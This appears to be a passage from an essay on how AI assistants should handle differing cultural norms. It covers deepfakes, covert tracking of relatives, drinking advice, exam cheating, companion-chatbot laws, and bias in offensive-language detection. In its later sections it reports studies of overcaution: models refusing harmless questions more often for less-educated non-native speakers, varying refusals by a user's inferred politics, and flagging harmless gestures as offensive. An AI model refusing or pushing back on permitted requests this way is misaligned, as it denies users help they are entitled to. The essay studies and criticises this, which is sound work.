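He expects the thin part to consist mostly of prohibitions, such as those against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. In his view, each society has a full morality of its own from the start, rather than building one by adding local details to this short list. The overlap between these moralities becomes visible when something terrible happens.

Walzer's list doesn't include politeness or self-care, which Lange and colleagues mention as norms for an assistant to uphold. People disagree even about what the words on the list cover. Nearly everyone condemns oppression, but a father who forbids his adult daughter to travel may think he is protecting her.

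The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) lists interests that a developer shouldn't let local custom override, including security of person, privacy, honour and reputation, and freedom of movement within a country. It was written mainly for governments, so it can't be used to decide when an assistant should refuse a request.

An obvious objection to relying on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is that it may reflect only the values of the people who wrote it. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how such a declaration could avoid expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote on it. But the drafters included Peng-chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, and Mehta had "all men" changed to "all human beings". In 1993, 171 states reaffirmed that human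 rights are universal, though many of those governments had never consulted their own people.

The objection is more serious for AI, because the people who set an assistant's minimum standards work for a private company, probably in California. The company should keep the list short, publish it, and test each item with people from many societies, including those most likely to be harmed. But the objection doesn't show that the assistant should follow local norms instead, because the people those norms restrict often had little say in them either.

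### Acid attacks and sexual deepfakes

The acid attack is an easy test of the common minimum. Bangladesh passed two laws against such attacks in 2002, when they were frequent there, so people may condemn a crime even where it is common. Context still matters, because a novelist may need a scene about an attack and a bystander may need to know how to treat a burn. The assistant should answer the first-aid question immediately in every country, because a delay could blind someone.

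No society has a tradition about sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, but many existing norms condemn them. One person may object that the woman in the image never consented, another that it dishonours her, and a third that all pornography is immoral. All three can agree that an assistant shouldn't make the image, but they would disagree about whether it should make one for a performer who wants a synthetic image of herself. The common minimum should therefore require assistants to refuse to make these images without consent, and operators and local law can decide whether to allow requests like the performer's.

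The assistant also has to choose its reason carefully. If it tells a user that the image would shame the woman's family, it repeats an idea that may endanger her, since some families punish the woman for the shame. Saying "She hasn't agreed to this, and it could do her serious harm" avoids that problem and makes sense almost anywhere.

Laws on sexual deepfakes differ between countries. South Korea made it a crime in 2024 even to possess or watch them, while the United States' Take It Down Act of 2025 targets people who publish them. An assistant should refuse to make one even where no law forbids it, because the person depicted may live in another country and the user can send the image anywhere.

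### Whose norms count

In these cases the user's wishes conflict with the interests of someone outside the conversation. The requirements of the operator, the developer and the law may also conflict with the user's wishes or with each other.

People can usually give up protections that exist for their own benefit. A user can ask for brutal feedback, and an operator can let customers swear at its software. But neither can consent for a woman depicted in a deepfake. An operator can therefore make an assistant stricter than the common minimum, or more relaxed about manners, but can't authorise it to help harm third parties. The same limit applies to the developer, which has a commercial reason to please users and operators.

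The law is public and can protect people whom local custom ignores, but it can also require injustice. Where the law punishes homosexuality, an assistant shouldn't help a user work out whether a neighbour is gay. A developer may have to obey a law that bans certain information. In that case the assistant can say that it can't answer here, but it has no reason to reproach the user for asking.

In a harder case, a man asks for help installing a hidden tracker on his 24-year-old sister's phone and setting up an alert for whenever she leaves town. He says brothers everywhere in his country do this.

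He may be right about his country, and that could affect how much we should blame him, but it doesn't mean his sister has consented. She isn't there to say whether she accepts the arrangement, and the secrecy suggests she might not. The assistant should decline to set up the tracker. It could say, "I can't help you track her without her knowledge, but I can help you talk to her about what worries you." This doesn't accuse him of being a tyrant, and it leaves him free to explain.

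His explanation might change the answer. His sister may be travelling alone and have asked him to follow her route, or the relative may be a grandfather with dementia who keeps getting lost. The assistant can ask whether the relative knows about the tracking, can switch it off, and would face consequences for doing so. If the relative can't make such decisions, the assistant can ask who has the legal authority to make them. These questions apply in any country, although people may answer them differently.

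Software has already enforced a norm of this kind. The Saudi government's app Absher let men decide whether women under their guardianship could travel abroad. In 2019 two sisters fled the country after secretly using their father's phone to give themselves permission. Later that year the government allowed women over 21 to travel without a guardian's consent. A developer who had treated the old rule as Saudi culture would have ignored the sisters' objection to it and been out of date within months.

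### Minorities within minorities

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin warned that giving a minority group special rights to preserve its customs can strengthen men's control over women in the group. Many customs concern marriage and family life, and the leaders who speak for the group are mostly older men. She thought women, especially young women, should take part in any negotiations over such rights. Political theorists call vulnerable members of a minority group "minorities within minorities."

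A developer who looks up "local norms" in a survey can make the mistake Okin describes. If 70% of people in a region approve of brothers monitoring their sisters, and most of the other 30% are young women, the average rating would make monitoring look acceptable even though many of the people it affects oppose it.

Uma Narayan, a feminist philosopher who grew up in India, criticises what she calls the package picture of cultures, which treats each culture as separate and fixed. In her view, cultures have always borrowed from one another and argued internally about what to keep. People with power often accept new technology as harmless while denouncing changes in women's lives as a betrayal of tradition. The brother is an example, since he wants to use a smartphone to defend a custom.

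Some of Okin's critics, including the legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri, replied that she judged other cultures from a Western position and underestimated the women in them. The objection matters for an assistant because a woman who asks for help following a strict family custom may have thought about it carefully. Narayan describes women in a Sufi community in Delhi who disliked some aspects of veiling but valued others, and who veiled partly because they would lose too much by refusing. Telling such a woman she is oppressed would be rude and presumptuous. The assistant can help her, and answer honestly if she asks about alternatives.

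Other users want to break with custom. A woman might ask for help writing to her parents to refuse a marriage they have arranged. If the assistant followed the majority norm, it would urge her to reconsider, siding with her parents. Her refusal may upset them, but it doesn't harm anyone in the sense that matters here, so the assistant should help her write the letter. It can use what it knows about local custom to make the letter more tactful or to ask whether she'll be safe after sending it.

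An assistant may have reason to excuse a user who follows local norms, but it shouldn't push back against someone just because she rejects those norms in her own life.

### Heavy drinking

An assistant would need some idea of what counts as excessive drinking to call it out, as Lange and colleagues recommend, and governments disagree about that. Kalinowski and Humphreys (2016), in *Governmental standard drink definitions and low-risk alcohol consumption guidelines in 37 countries*, examined 75 countries and found official definitions of a standard drink in 37. These definitions ranged from 8 to 20 grams of pure alcohol. Weekly limits for low-risk drinking ranged from 98 to 140 grams for women and 150 to 280 grams for men.

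Several limits have since changed, or never had universal support. *Interpreting the Evidence on Wine Consumption and Health* reports that Australia lowered its limit to 100 grams of alcohol a week in 2020, and that guidelines published in Canada in 2023 recommend no more than two drinks a week. Health Canada had not formally adopted them when *The increase in risk classification using Canada's Guidance on Alcohol and Health* was written. The British limit has been 14 units a week for both sexes since 2016, according to *Trends in Public Awareness and Knowledge of Drinking Guidelines*.

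Suppose a man drinks 150 grams of alcohol a week, about eleven American standard drinks. This table compares his drinking with the guidelines, using the older American and Polish figures from Conger (2016), *Low-risk drinking guidelines vary widely among countries*.

| Guideline | Weekly limit for men | A man who drinks 150 g |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2023 | 2 drinks (about 27 g) | Over the limit |
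| Australia, 2020 | 100 g | Over the limit |
| United Kingdom, 2016 | 14 units (about 111 g) | Over the limit |
| United States, as reported in 2016 | 196 g | Within the limit |
| Poland, as reported in 2016 | 280 g | Within the limit |

Until January 2026, American federal guidelines recommended at most one drink a day for women and two for men. They now simply advise adults to drink less (KFF, *New Federal Guidelines for Alcohol Use*, 2026). AASLD, the American liver specialists' association, objected to the loss of clear limits.

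Alcohol isn't safer in Poland than in Canada. Conger quotes Humphreys as saying that the countries' drinking limits can't all be right and may all be wrong. He attributes the variation to gaps in the research and to cultural attitudes. A limit combines an estimate of harm with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The Canadian guidelines rely mainly on a model that focuses on cancer and leaves out possible benefits for the heart.

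An assistant should give everyone who asks the same estimate of harm. If the man asks whether he drinks too much, it can tell him that his drinking exceeds several countries' limits and that experts disagree about where to draw the line, but it shouldn't reassure him just because he lives in Warsaw.

When an AI should raise a user's drinking unprompted can vary. *Proportion of At-Risk Alcohol Consumers According to the New French Guidelines* describes alcohol as part of France's cultural and social norms, so a French user's mention of wine with dinner is weak evidence of a problem. Where few people drink, someone who drinks alone every night may be more likely to have a problem. But that user may also have more to fear if anyone finds out, and needs discretion more than a reprimand.

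An assistant should respond to some warning signs in any culture. If the man says his hands shake until he has his first drink of the day, the assistant should tell him that this can be a sign of dependence. It should also warn him not to stop suddenly without medical advice, because withdrawal can be dangerous. If he says he is about to drive home drunk, it should try to stop him, because he could kill someone.

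### Whether to advise competent adults at all

Many people would say that a competent adult's drinking is nobody else's business. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel someone only to prevent harm to others, not for that person's own good. Lange and colleagues stay neutral on how to balance autonomy and paternalism, but they also write of holding users accountable for duties to themselves. The philosopher Marcus Singer doubted that such duties exist. He argued that a person who is owed a duty can release others from it, so I could release myself from a duty to myself whenever I liked, and it would not bind me.

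Part of the reply comes from Mill himself, who thought a person's self-destructive behaviour was a good reason for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him", but not for compelling him. An assistant that mentions the risk once leaves the man free to drink. He may not know that his weekly total exceeds several official limits, and telling him so helps him make his own decision.

This reply doesn't justify everything that Lange and colleagues propose. An assistant that became colder towards the man because he drank, or helped him less with his tax return, would be penalising him for a choice about his own life. Repeating the warning every evening after he had asked it to stop would also go too far. He could fairly complain that the assistant was supervising him when he had only asked for help. If he later describes a serious new symptom, the assistant should speak up again because it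 has something new to tell him.

Singer's argument suggests that the assistant should speak out of concern rather than demand that the user justify himself. Some families expect relatives to intervene repeatedly, and a user from such a family might find one mild remark uncaring. The assistant can ask how much he wants it to say.

### Cheating in exams

Cheating differs from drinking because it harms other people. In *Tolerance of Cheating* (2002), the economist Jan Magnus and colleagues asked students in Russia, the Netherlands, Israel and the United States what they thought of three students in an imaginary case. One student copies from another during an exam, with the other's consent, and the third reports them.

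Students' attitudes to cheating differed greatly between countries and between levels of study. Russian students were much more tolerant of it than American students. Magnus and colleagues asked for opinions about a story, so the results don't show how often anyone cheats. Opinions of the student in the story who reports the copying may also mainly reflect attitudes to informers, since a student can think that copying is wrong and still despise the classmate who reports it.

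The study shows why an assistant shouldn't simply adopt the norms of people like its user. Students may forgive each other for copying, but the exam also matters to classmates who didn't cheat, to the university and to employers who rely on its grades. If a student asks how to hide a phone during an exam, the assistant should decline in both Moscow and Boston.

What counts as cheating varies with the course and the teacher, including whether students may use notes or work on problems together. A student who uploads a question and asks for a solution may be revising from last year's paper, so the assistant can ask "Is this a practice question?" before it suspects cheating. It should follow the course's rules rather than national stereotypes about cheating.

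The tone of the assistant's refusal can vary too. A student who has grown up where everyone copies may find a lecture on integrity absurd, and an offer to explain the material before tomorrow's exam will probably do more good. The assistant can refuse to help a student cheat without reporting them to the university, and the metanorms about informers are a reason not to report them unless the operator has announced such reporting.

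### Attachment to a chatbot

A user who says every night that a chatbot is their only friend may be lonely, but they haven't wronged anyone. Governments have nevertheless begun to decide when a companion chatbot should respond to attachment. China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026, and California approved its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. The Chinese duties in the table come from *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full rules by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. The Californian duties come from the text of SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025).

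| Trigger | China | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of excessive dependence | Prominent reminders that the replies come from AI | No duty |
| Long continuous use | A reminder about time every two hours, for all users | By default, a reminder to take a break every three hours, for users known to be minors |
| Extreme distress | Calming replies that encourage the user to seek help | No separate duty |
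| Suicidal thoughts or danger to life | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, when the danger is clear | Referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| Possible confusion with a human | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | A notice if a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors |
| A user is a minor | No virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent for other companion services under 14 | Measures against sexual images and against telling minors to engage in sexual conduct |

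Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an English summary of the Chinese rules, ties the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, but in the full text the reminder applies to all continuous use. The rules don't define excessive dependence, so each provider has to decide when a devoted user has become dependent. The rules don't cover ordinary customer service, work or education tools unless those tools offer continuing emotional interaction.

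The main difference concerns adults who are attached to a chatbot but not in danger. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rules with laws in New York and California. Xin writes that the American approach leaves adults to decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and to bear the consequences, with the law intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach, in Xin's account, treats users as vulnerable and considers how the relationship affects their place in society.

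This contrast is useful, but laws don't necessarily show what people believe. The Chinese rules also ban content that violates "core socialist values", which reflects the government's priorities and may not match the norms of a lonely user in Chengdu. And California has since become much stricter about children. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026).

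SB 1119 replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, it takes effect in January 2027, with most duties starting that July. Operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, simulating romantic interest in them or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, children will be limited to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day. The two governments now agree that, for children, attachment itself can be a reason to act.

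Neither government requires a chatbot to turn cold towards an attached user, or even to adopt the more neutral tone that Lange and colleagues suggest. The Chinese rules put much of the responsibility on the provider. In the English wording in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), providers must not "excessively cater to users" or induce emotional dependency. This seems fairer than sanctioning the user, because a company that designs an irresistible companion has little standing to punish someone for becoming attached to it.

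AI companions can reasonably differ in when they mention a user's dependence on them. An adult in California may see a reminder every two hours as nagging, while a user elsewhere may expect a service to look after them. Time spent talking is a crude measure of dependence, since someone might talk for three hours after a funeral and not return for a month. Cancelled plans and missed meals would be better signs. If these come up, the companion could say, warmly, that it hopes the user will call a friend this week.

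Contacting a user's family requires more caution than the Chinese rules suggest. A call to a parent could save the lives of many users in danger. But a gay user whose family would throw him out, or a woman hiding from her brother, might stop confiding in a companion that could call their relatives. A provider can let users choose their own emergency contact, so that those who fear their relatives can name a friend.

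Four protections shouldn't depend on the user's country. A companion chatbot should tell users the truth about being an AI, let them leave without pleading with them to stay, and never use their attachment to sell them things. If a user is suicidal, it should keep talking to them and help them reach someone who can protect them.

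## How an AI system could tell which norms apply, and how it errs

When a user writes "wrong file, dimwit", an assistant has to estimate whether the message breaks a norm that applies to that user. It learns to do this partly from ordinary text and partly from people paid by developers to label messages as offensive or harmless. If raters in different countries disagree, what the assistant treats as an insult depends on which raters the developers chose.

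### How far raters disagree

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found English-language social media comments. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. The regions disagreed about some comments. For example, most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries were offended by a remark blaming feminism for transgender athletes, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region, and China and its neighbours were not.

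But people from the same region barely agreed with each other either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, while agreement with people from other regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Agreement was low partly because the researchers picked half of the comments as likely to divide raters. Even so, region is a weak predictor of how someone will take a borderline remark. Davani and colleagues also warn that moderation policies shouldn't necessarily differ for a group just because it finds more content offensive.

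National differences were clearer in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), which had people in five English-speaking countries label 1,580 posts as hateful or not. Five people in each country labelled each post, and the majority label became that country's label. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%. Because raters always disagree somewhat, the researchers also compared random groups of raters. These agreed with each other more than pairs of countries did on average, which suggests that nationality made some difference. But when the researchers read the disputed posts, the main causes of disagreement seemed to be sarcasm and personal views on divisive topics. An assistant couldn't work out from a user's country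 alone whether "brilliant work, as always" is sarcastic.

A newer analysis gives a further reason not to judge users by nationality. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, split the D3CODE raters into two similar halves and looked for patterns in each. Only about half of the patterns appeared in both. For example, Egyptian raters responded distinctively to abusive words in one half but not in the other. A developer who had seen only that one half might have adjusted an assistant for Egypt based on a pattern that other Egyptians didn't share. How much a rater cared about protecting people from harm was the only personal characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves.

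Hostile messages may also have more in common across languages than hostile words do. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, analysed 3,323 hateful comments in English, Chinese and Malay, all from Singapore-focused pages in 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, the languages differed most in which groups the comments attacked (0.25), less in what threat the group supposedly posed (0.15), and least in the moral values (0.08) and emotions (0.07) that the comments expressed. This suggests that contempt, or talk of betrayal and impurity, might be recognisable in all three languages. The evidence is limited because a language model labelled English machine translations of the comments, which could have made the languages look more alike.

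Ferrara also found that models are much better at typical cases than at hard ones. The best of eight models scored 0.91 for agreement with human judgement on a representative sample of comments, but only 0.42 on deliberately ambiguous ones. An assistant can therefore do well on an ordinary test of offensive language and still be unreliable on borderline messages, where cultural differences matter most.

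These four studies concern remarks about people, often about whole groups. They don't show how anyone would judge a user who swears at software.

### What models know about local norms

Gestures are a convenient test of cultural knowledge, because the same sign can be friendly in one country and obscene in another. People in the United States cross their fingers for luck, but the gesture can be deeply offensive to women in parts of Vietnam. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings for 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. The raters came from 51 countries and sometimes judged gestures in a neighbouring country rather than their own.

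The researchers then asked language models which combinations were offensive. The models correctly labelled between 63% and 99% of the offensive combinations but only between 1% and 61% of the harmless ones. The model that scored 99% on the offensive combinations scored 1% on the harmless ones, so it called almost everything offensive. GPT-4o, which was given pictures, correctly labelled 87% of the offensive combinations and 42% of the harmless ones.

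Models made the opposite mistake when the question didn't mention offence. When asked which gesture to use in a given country, to wish someone luck for example, GPT-4 suggested the American gesture in 36% of cases where it would offend people there. The same kind of model can therefore flag too much when asked to look for offence and miss real offence otherwise, so a developer who instructs an assistant to watch for disrespect should expect false alarms.

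Lee and colleagues found a similar bias towards a few countries. Language models matched labels from the United States, Britain and Australia better than those from Singapore and South Africa, and they had difficulty predicting a country's labels even when the researchers named the country.

Etiquette tests gave similar results. NormAd, a 2024 benchmark by Abhinav Rao and colleagues, contains roughly 2,600 short descriptions of social situations in 75 countries and tests whether models can judge if the behaviour is acceptable. The best models scored below 82% even when the question included the relevant norm, compared with over 95% for people. Models scored below 60% when given only the country and an abstract value. SafeWorld, another 2024 benchmark, tests whether models' answers respect norms and laws in 50 countries.

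All these results come from models that are several generations old, and current models may do much better. But a high score would show only that a model knows a country's etiquette. An assistant also has to judge whether that etiquette applies to a particular user, which these benchmarks don't test.

The right training data can help. In *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2025) trained a model on hate speech in other languages and tested it on Persian tweets. On a 0 to 100 scale that accounts for both missed toxic tweets and false alarms, it scored 57 after training on English, 81 after Arabic and 86 after Indonesian. Indonesian is unrelated to Persian and uses a different script, so they attribute its advantage to cultural similarity. The comparison isn't quite even, because the English data covered three kinds of toxic language and the Indonesian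 data only one. Still, a developer who wants an assistant to recognise insults in Persian shouldn't assume that the largest English dataset is the best place to start.

### Who receives pushback by mistake

The best-documented errors affect speakers of African American English. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that automatic detectors were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. Human raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect, so some of the bias came from people who had misread the dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports the same bias in detectors trained on each of five collections of tweets.

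Raters' attitudes affect their ratings, as does their knowledge. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate African American English as more toxic and anti-Black remarks as less toxic. The raters' race made no difference to how they rated the dialect, so hiring a racially diverse group of raters may not remove this bias.

The bias was still there several years later. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) found bias in most of the widely used tools they tested on tweets, YouTube comments and interview transcripts. Google's Perspective tool gave a higher toxicity score to a message ending "The police murder us" than to a polite sentence saying that African-Americans deserve to die.

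Automated detectors also misclassify slurs that groups reuse among themselves. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review a 2021 test that included friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". The four detectors tested classified only about 18% to 40% of these messages correctly, but they were almost perfect on ordinary swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Their training data presumably included plenty of cheerful swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. The paper also cites research in which a tool scored the accounts of some prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it mistook playful insults for real ones.

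*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) argues that such errors are inevitable when a system looks for toxicity in the words alone. It defines toxicity as occurring when an audience perceives a violation of norms and is stressed by it. By this definition, "dimwit" typed privately to a coding assistant is barely toxic, since no other person reads it. This suggests that a toxicity score is a poor trigger for pushback. The definition doesn't settle whether the assistant should object, because the developer may be worried about the user's habits rather than anyone's stress.

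People who write in a second language may sound rude without knowing it. In an example the linguist Jenny Thomas gave in 1983, a Russian speaker who is asked in English whether a restaurant is good may answer "of course", meaning a friendly "yes, indeed". An English listener may hear "what a stupid question". Thomas pointed out that listeners usually recognise bad grammar as a language problem, but blame this kind of mistake on the speaker's character. An AI assistant is especially likely to misjudge a user in this way when the user's grammar is perfect.

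Some evidence suggests that models treat these users worse. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave three models from 2024 factual questions along with short biographies of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated person who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. The questions were harmless and the users polite, so the extra refusals were a response only to who the users appeared to be.

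Disability can affect what people say and how they phrase it. Some people with Tourette syndrome say obscene words involuntarily, and some people who have lost most of their speech after a stroke can still swear. A voice assistant could classify either as abuse. Someone who types by moving their eyes may leave out "please" because every letter takes effort. Merely mentioning a disability can also trigger a false alarm. Sabadin and colleagues tested a keyword filter that flagged harmless messages because they contained the Chinese word for disabled people.

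These users either have broken no norm or aren't responsible for breaking one. Many of them have also had people misjudge how they speak, so another correction, this time from software, may hurt them more than it hurts the average user. In the decision rule, this makes C1, the harm of mistaken pushback, larger for the people an assistant is most likely to misread.

### Clues about the user, and how they mislead

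An assistant could avoid some of these errors if it knew which norms its user lived by. It has several sources of evidence, but none is very reliable.

The language of a message is the easiest signal to use. It can show which words the user might know as insults, but not which norms the user follows, since people in Lagos, Glasgow and Singapore all write to assistants in English. An assistant that takes English as a sign of American norms will misjudge most of them. People also switch between languages and scripts. An assistant may judge someone who writes Hindi in Latin letters less accurately than someone who writes it in its usual script, even if their manners are the same.

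Location shows where a device is, or appears to be, so it will mislead an assistant about a Turkish nurse in Berlin, a tourist or someone using a virtual private network (VPN). Even a correct location supports only a weak guess about a user's norms, as the ratings from D3CODE show. The guess can also be insulting. If an assistant becomes more formal with a user because they live in Cairo, they may reasonably object to being treated as a typical Egyptian.

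Users sometimes say who they are, which seems more reliable than guessing, but models may draw unwarranted conclusions from it. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested this in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* with GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. They began each chat with a short introduction that revealed something about an imaginary user, then made a request that the model sometimes refused. They sent more than 225,000 requests.

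The model refused requests for conservative arguments 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. It refused requests for liberal arguments 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. It also seemed to infer users' politics from irrelevant details. The more conservative an American football team's supporters were, the more closely the refusals its fans got resembled those conservatives got (correlation 0.42). As far as is known, nobody designed the model to vary its refusals in this way.

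Li and colleagues also report that the model refused dangerous or illegal requests more often when the user was a woman, Asian-American or young. This result is less certain because GPT-3.5 wrote the introductions itself, with only five for each identity. Two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could produce different refusal rates on these requests, so the gap between men and women might partly reflect the particular introductions used. The political requests didn't have this problem.

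The experiment shows what developers should test for, though not how often current assistants do the same thing. An assistant with a long memory may know a user's age, religion and favourite team. An instruction to adapt to the user's culture can seem to justify using these details, and the assistant might then change what it refuses as well as its tone.

A user's stated preference is better evidence of which norms apply than their stated identity. A user who writes "Feel free to swear, I do" has told the assistant how they want to talk, whereas the assistant has to guess if the user writes only "I'm Australian." Stated preferences can still mislead. A user may have set one years ago, a teenager may be using a parent's account, and a hostile user may claim that everything they say is a joke. One person's preference also doesn't cover colleagues who share the chat.

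An operator's settings deserve a lot of weight, but operators can mistakenly picture only one kind of customer. A Dutch company may set up its support agent for customers as direct as its own staff, then sell the product in Jakarta. The company also has a commercial interest in not annoying its largest group of customers, but the assistant may be misreading a smaller group.

The conversation is probably the best evidence of which norms apply. A system can compare an insult with how the user has talked so far without guessing their nationality, and this works for people who don't resemble their compatriots. However, the system has nothing to compare the first message with. If a user is abusive from the start, a system that judges each message by that user's habits would treat the abuse as normal and miss violations.

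Context also doesn't remove all ambiguity. For *ToxiREX* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen had native speakers of six languages judge almost 3,000 Reddit comments within their original conversations. Where the raters seemed to disagree, they had often read the comment in different but defensible ways. A model may also use context poorly. Yerukola and colleagues found that describing the scene of a gesture barely changed language models' judgements, and made models working from pictures call harmless gestures offensive even more often.

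### What developers could do about the errors

The simplest remedy is to ask the user before judging them. Asking "Did I get something wrong?" lets a frustrated user explain the problem without accusing them of anything. Asking "Is that how people talk where you come from?" would be worse than the original mistake. The user should also be able to answer without revealing anything private. Someone with Tourette syndrome, for example, shouldn't have to disclose it to a bank's chatbot to get their card unblocked.

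Asking users what they meant burdens some more than others, because an assistant asks most often when it is confused, and some users confuse it more often. Suppose it mistakes 10% of one group's friendly messages for hostile ones, and 30% of another's. Over 20 friendly messages, a user in the first group would have to explain themselves twice, and a user in the second six times. Each question is harmless, but six would make the second user feel distrusted. An assistant should therefore remember the user's answer and let trivial rudeness pass without asking.

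Starting with a mild, reversible response limits the damage when the assistant guesses wrong. A response is reversible if the user can notice it and undo it with an explanation. For example, a user can correct an assistant that says "I'll keep this brief, but tell me if I've misread you", but can't correct a "hostile user" label stored in memory where they can't see it. Mild responses don't help much with violations the assistant misses, but missing plain rudeness to software does little harm.

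When operators set the thresholds, the assistant has to guess less, but this doesn't help users whom the operator has misjudged. Operators could reduce this problem by describing their audience and giving examples of acceptable messages, instead of choosing a number for strictness. A game company might tell the assistant that players routinely insult each other's skill but not each other's families. The assistant could then use that description to judge an insult the company hadn't listed.

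Developers could also ask panels of local people to set standards. The evidence on raters suggests that a panel of five people from one country would mostly reflect those five people's views, and that a panel without dialect speakers would repeat the errors that Sap and colleagues found. Panels need members from the groups whose speech outsiders misread, and enough people to show where a community disagrees. Maurer and colleagues suggest recruiting members according to the content being judged. For slurs aimed at women, for example, developers should ask many women from different backgrounds.

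A panel should read realistic messages to an assistant and judge both whether each message is rude and which response would be fitting. It should also publish its disagreements. If 55% of a panel consider a joke acceptable, the assistant should treat the question as unsettled rather than take the majority view as the community's rule. Panels are slow and slang changes quickly, so their judgements need regular updating.

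Finally, users need a way to complain that works even after the assistant has ended the chat. A person with authority to correct the record should read the complaints, since the model that misread the user may misread the complaint too. But complaints will mostly reveal mistaken pushback rather than missed violations, because users hardly ever complain when an assistant lets their insults pass. Confident users who write the company's language well will also complain more than people who are used to being misunderstood, so a group that never complains may be getting good treatment or may have given up on the product.

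A general-purpose assistant does the most good by asking users and responding mildly, because both protect users it has misread, even if it doesn't know why it misread them. Panels and complaints are better for finding out which groups it keeps misreading.

### Comparing errors between groups

To tell whether these remedies work, a developer needs to measure both kinds of error in each group. Sabadin and colleagues propose a way to do this for systems that detect harmful content, and most of it could be adapted to pushback. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds such systems, but their method doesn't favour any particular product.

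For pushback, the test would use messages that people from each community wrote, not translations. The messages would come in pairs with similar wording but different intent. For example, one user might write "you useless machine" as a joke after a success, while another might write it after abusing the assistant for ten minutes. People from the same community would judge which messages break a norm and what response would fit. The developer would then run the assistant on all the messages and record every form of pushback, including a cooler tone or less thorough help.

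For each group, the developer would report the share of innocent messages that received pushback and the share of violations that received none. Reporting only one of these can be very misleading, as Sabadin and colleagues found when they tested five systems on hate speech in eleven languages. The table shows some of their results for a keyword filter and two newer models that screen messages for safety. Each cell gives the share of harmless messages the system flagged, then the share of hateful messages without slurs or swearing that it missed.

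| Language | Keyword filter | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% / 60.7% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| German | 30.6% / 83.4% | 31.0% / 15.9% | 65.4% / 5.5% |
| Arabic | 4.3% / 100% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% / 100% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The keyword filter raised no false alarms in Hindi because it recognised nothing written in Hindi. If its developers had reported only false alarms, it would have seemed to treat Hindi speakers perfectly. PolyGuard missed almost no hate in English, but it flagged three in five harmless messages. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the harmless messages were deliberately difficult and the two newer models were built to screen requests to AI systems, not to find hate speech.

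Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system could tell hateful messages from harmless lookalikes, regardless of its threshold. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In nine of the languages, the average score was 0.65 for a small model and 0.81 for each of the two larger ones. In Arabic and Hindi, the scores stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, so the gap between languages was wider for the more capable models. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless messages as hateful.

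Small tests can show differences between groups that don't exist. Suppose an assistant has the same 10% error rate in each of ten groups. With 100 messages per group, chance will make the worst group look about 9 points worse than the best, on average. With 400 messages per group, the expected gap is still 4.6 points. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 200 messages per group to have a good chance of detecting a group with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. Each kind of error needs its own messages, so a thorough test would be expensive, particularly for small communities.

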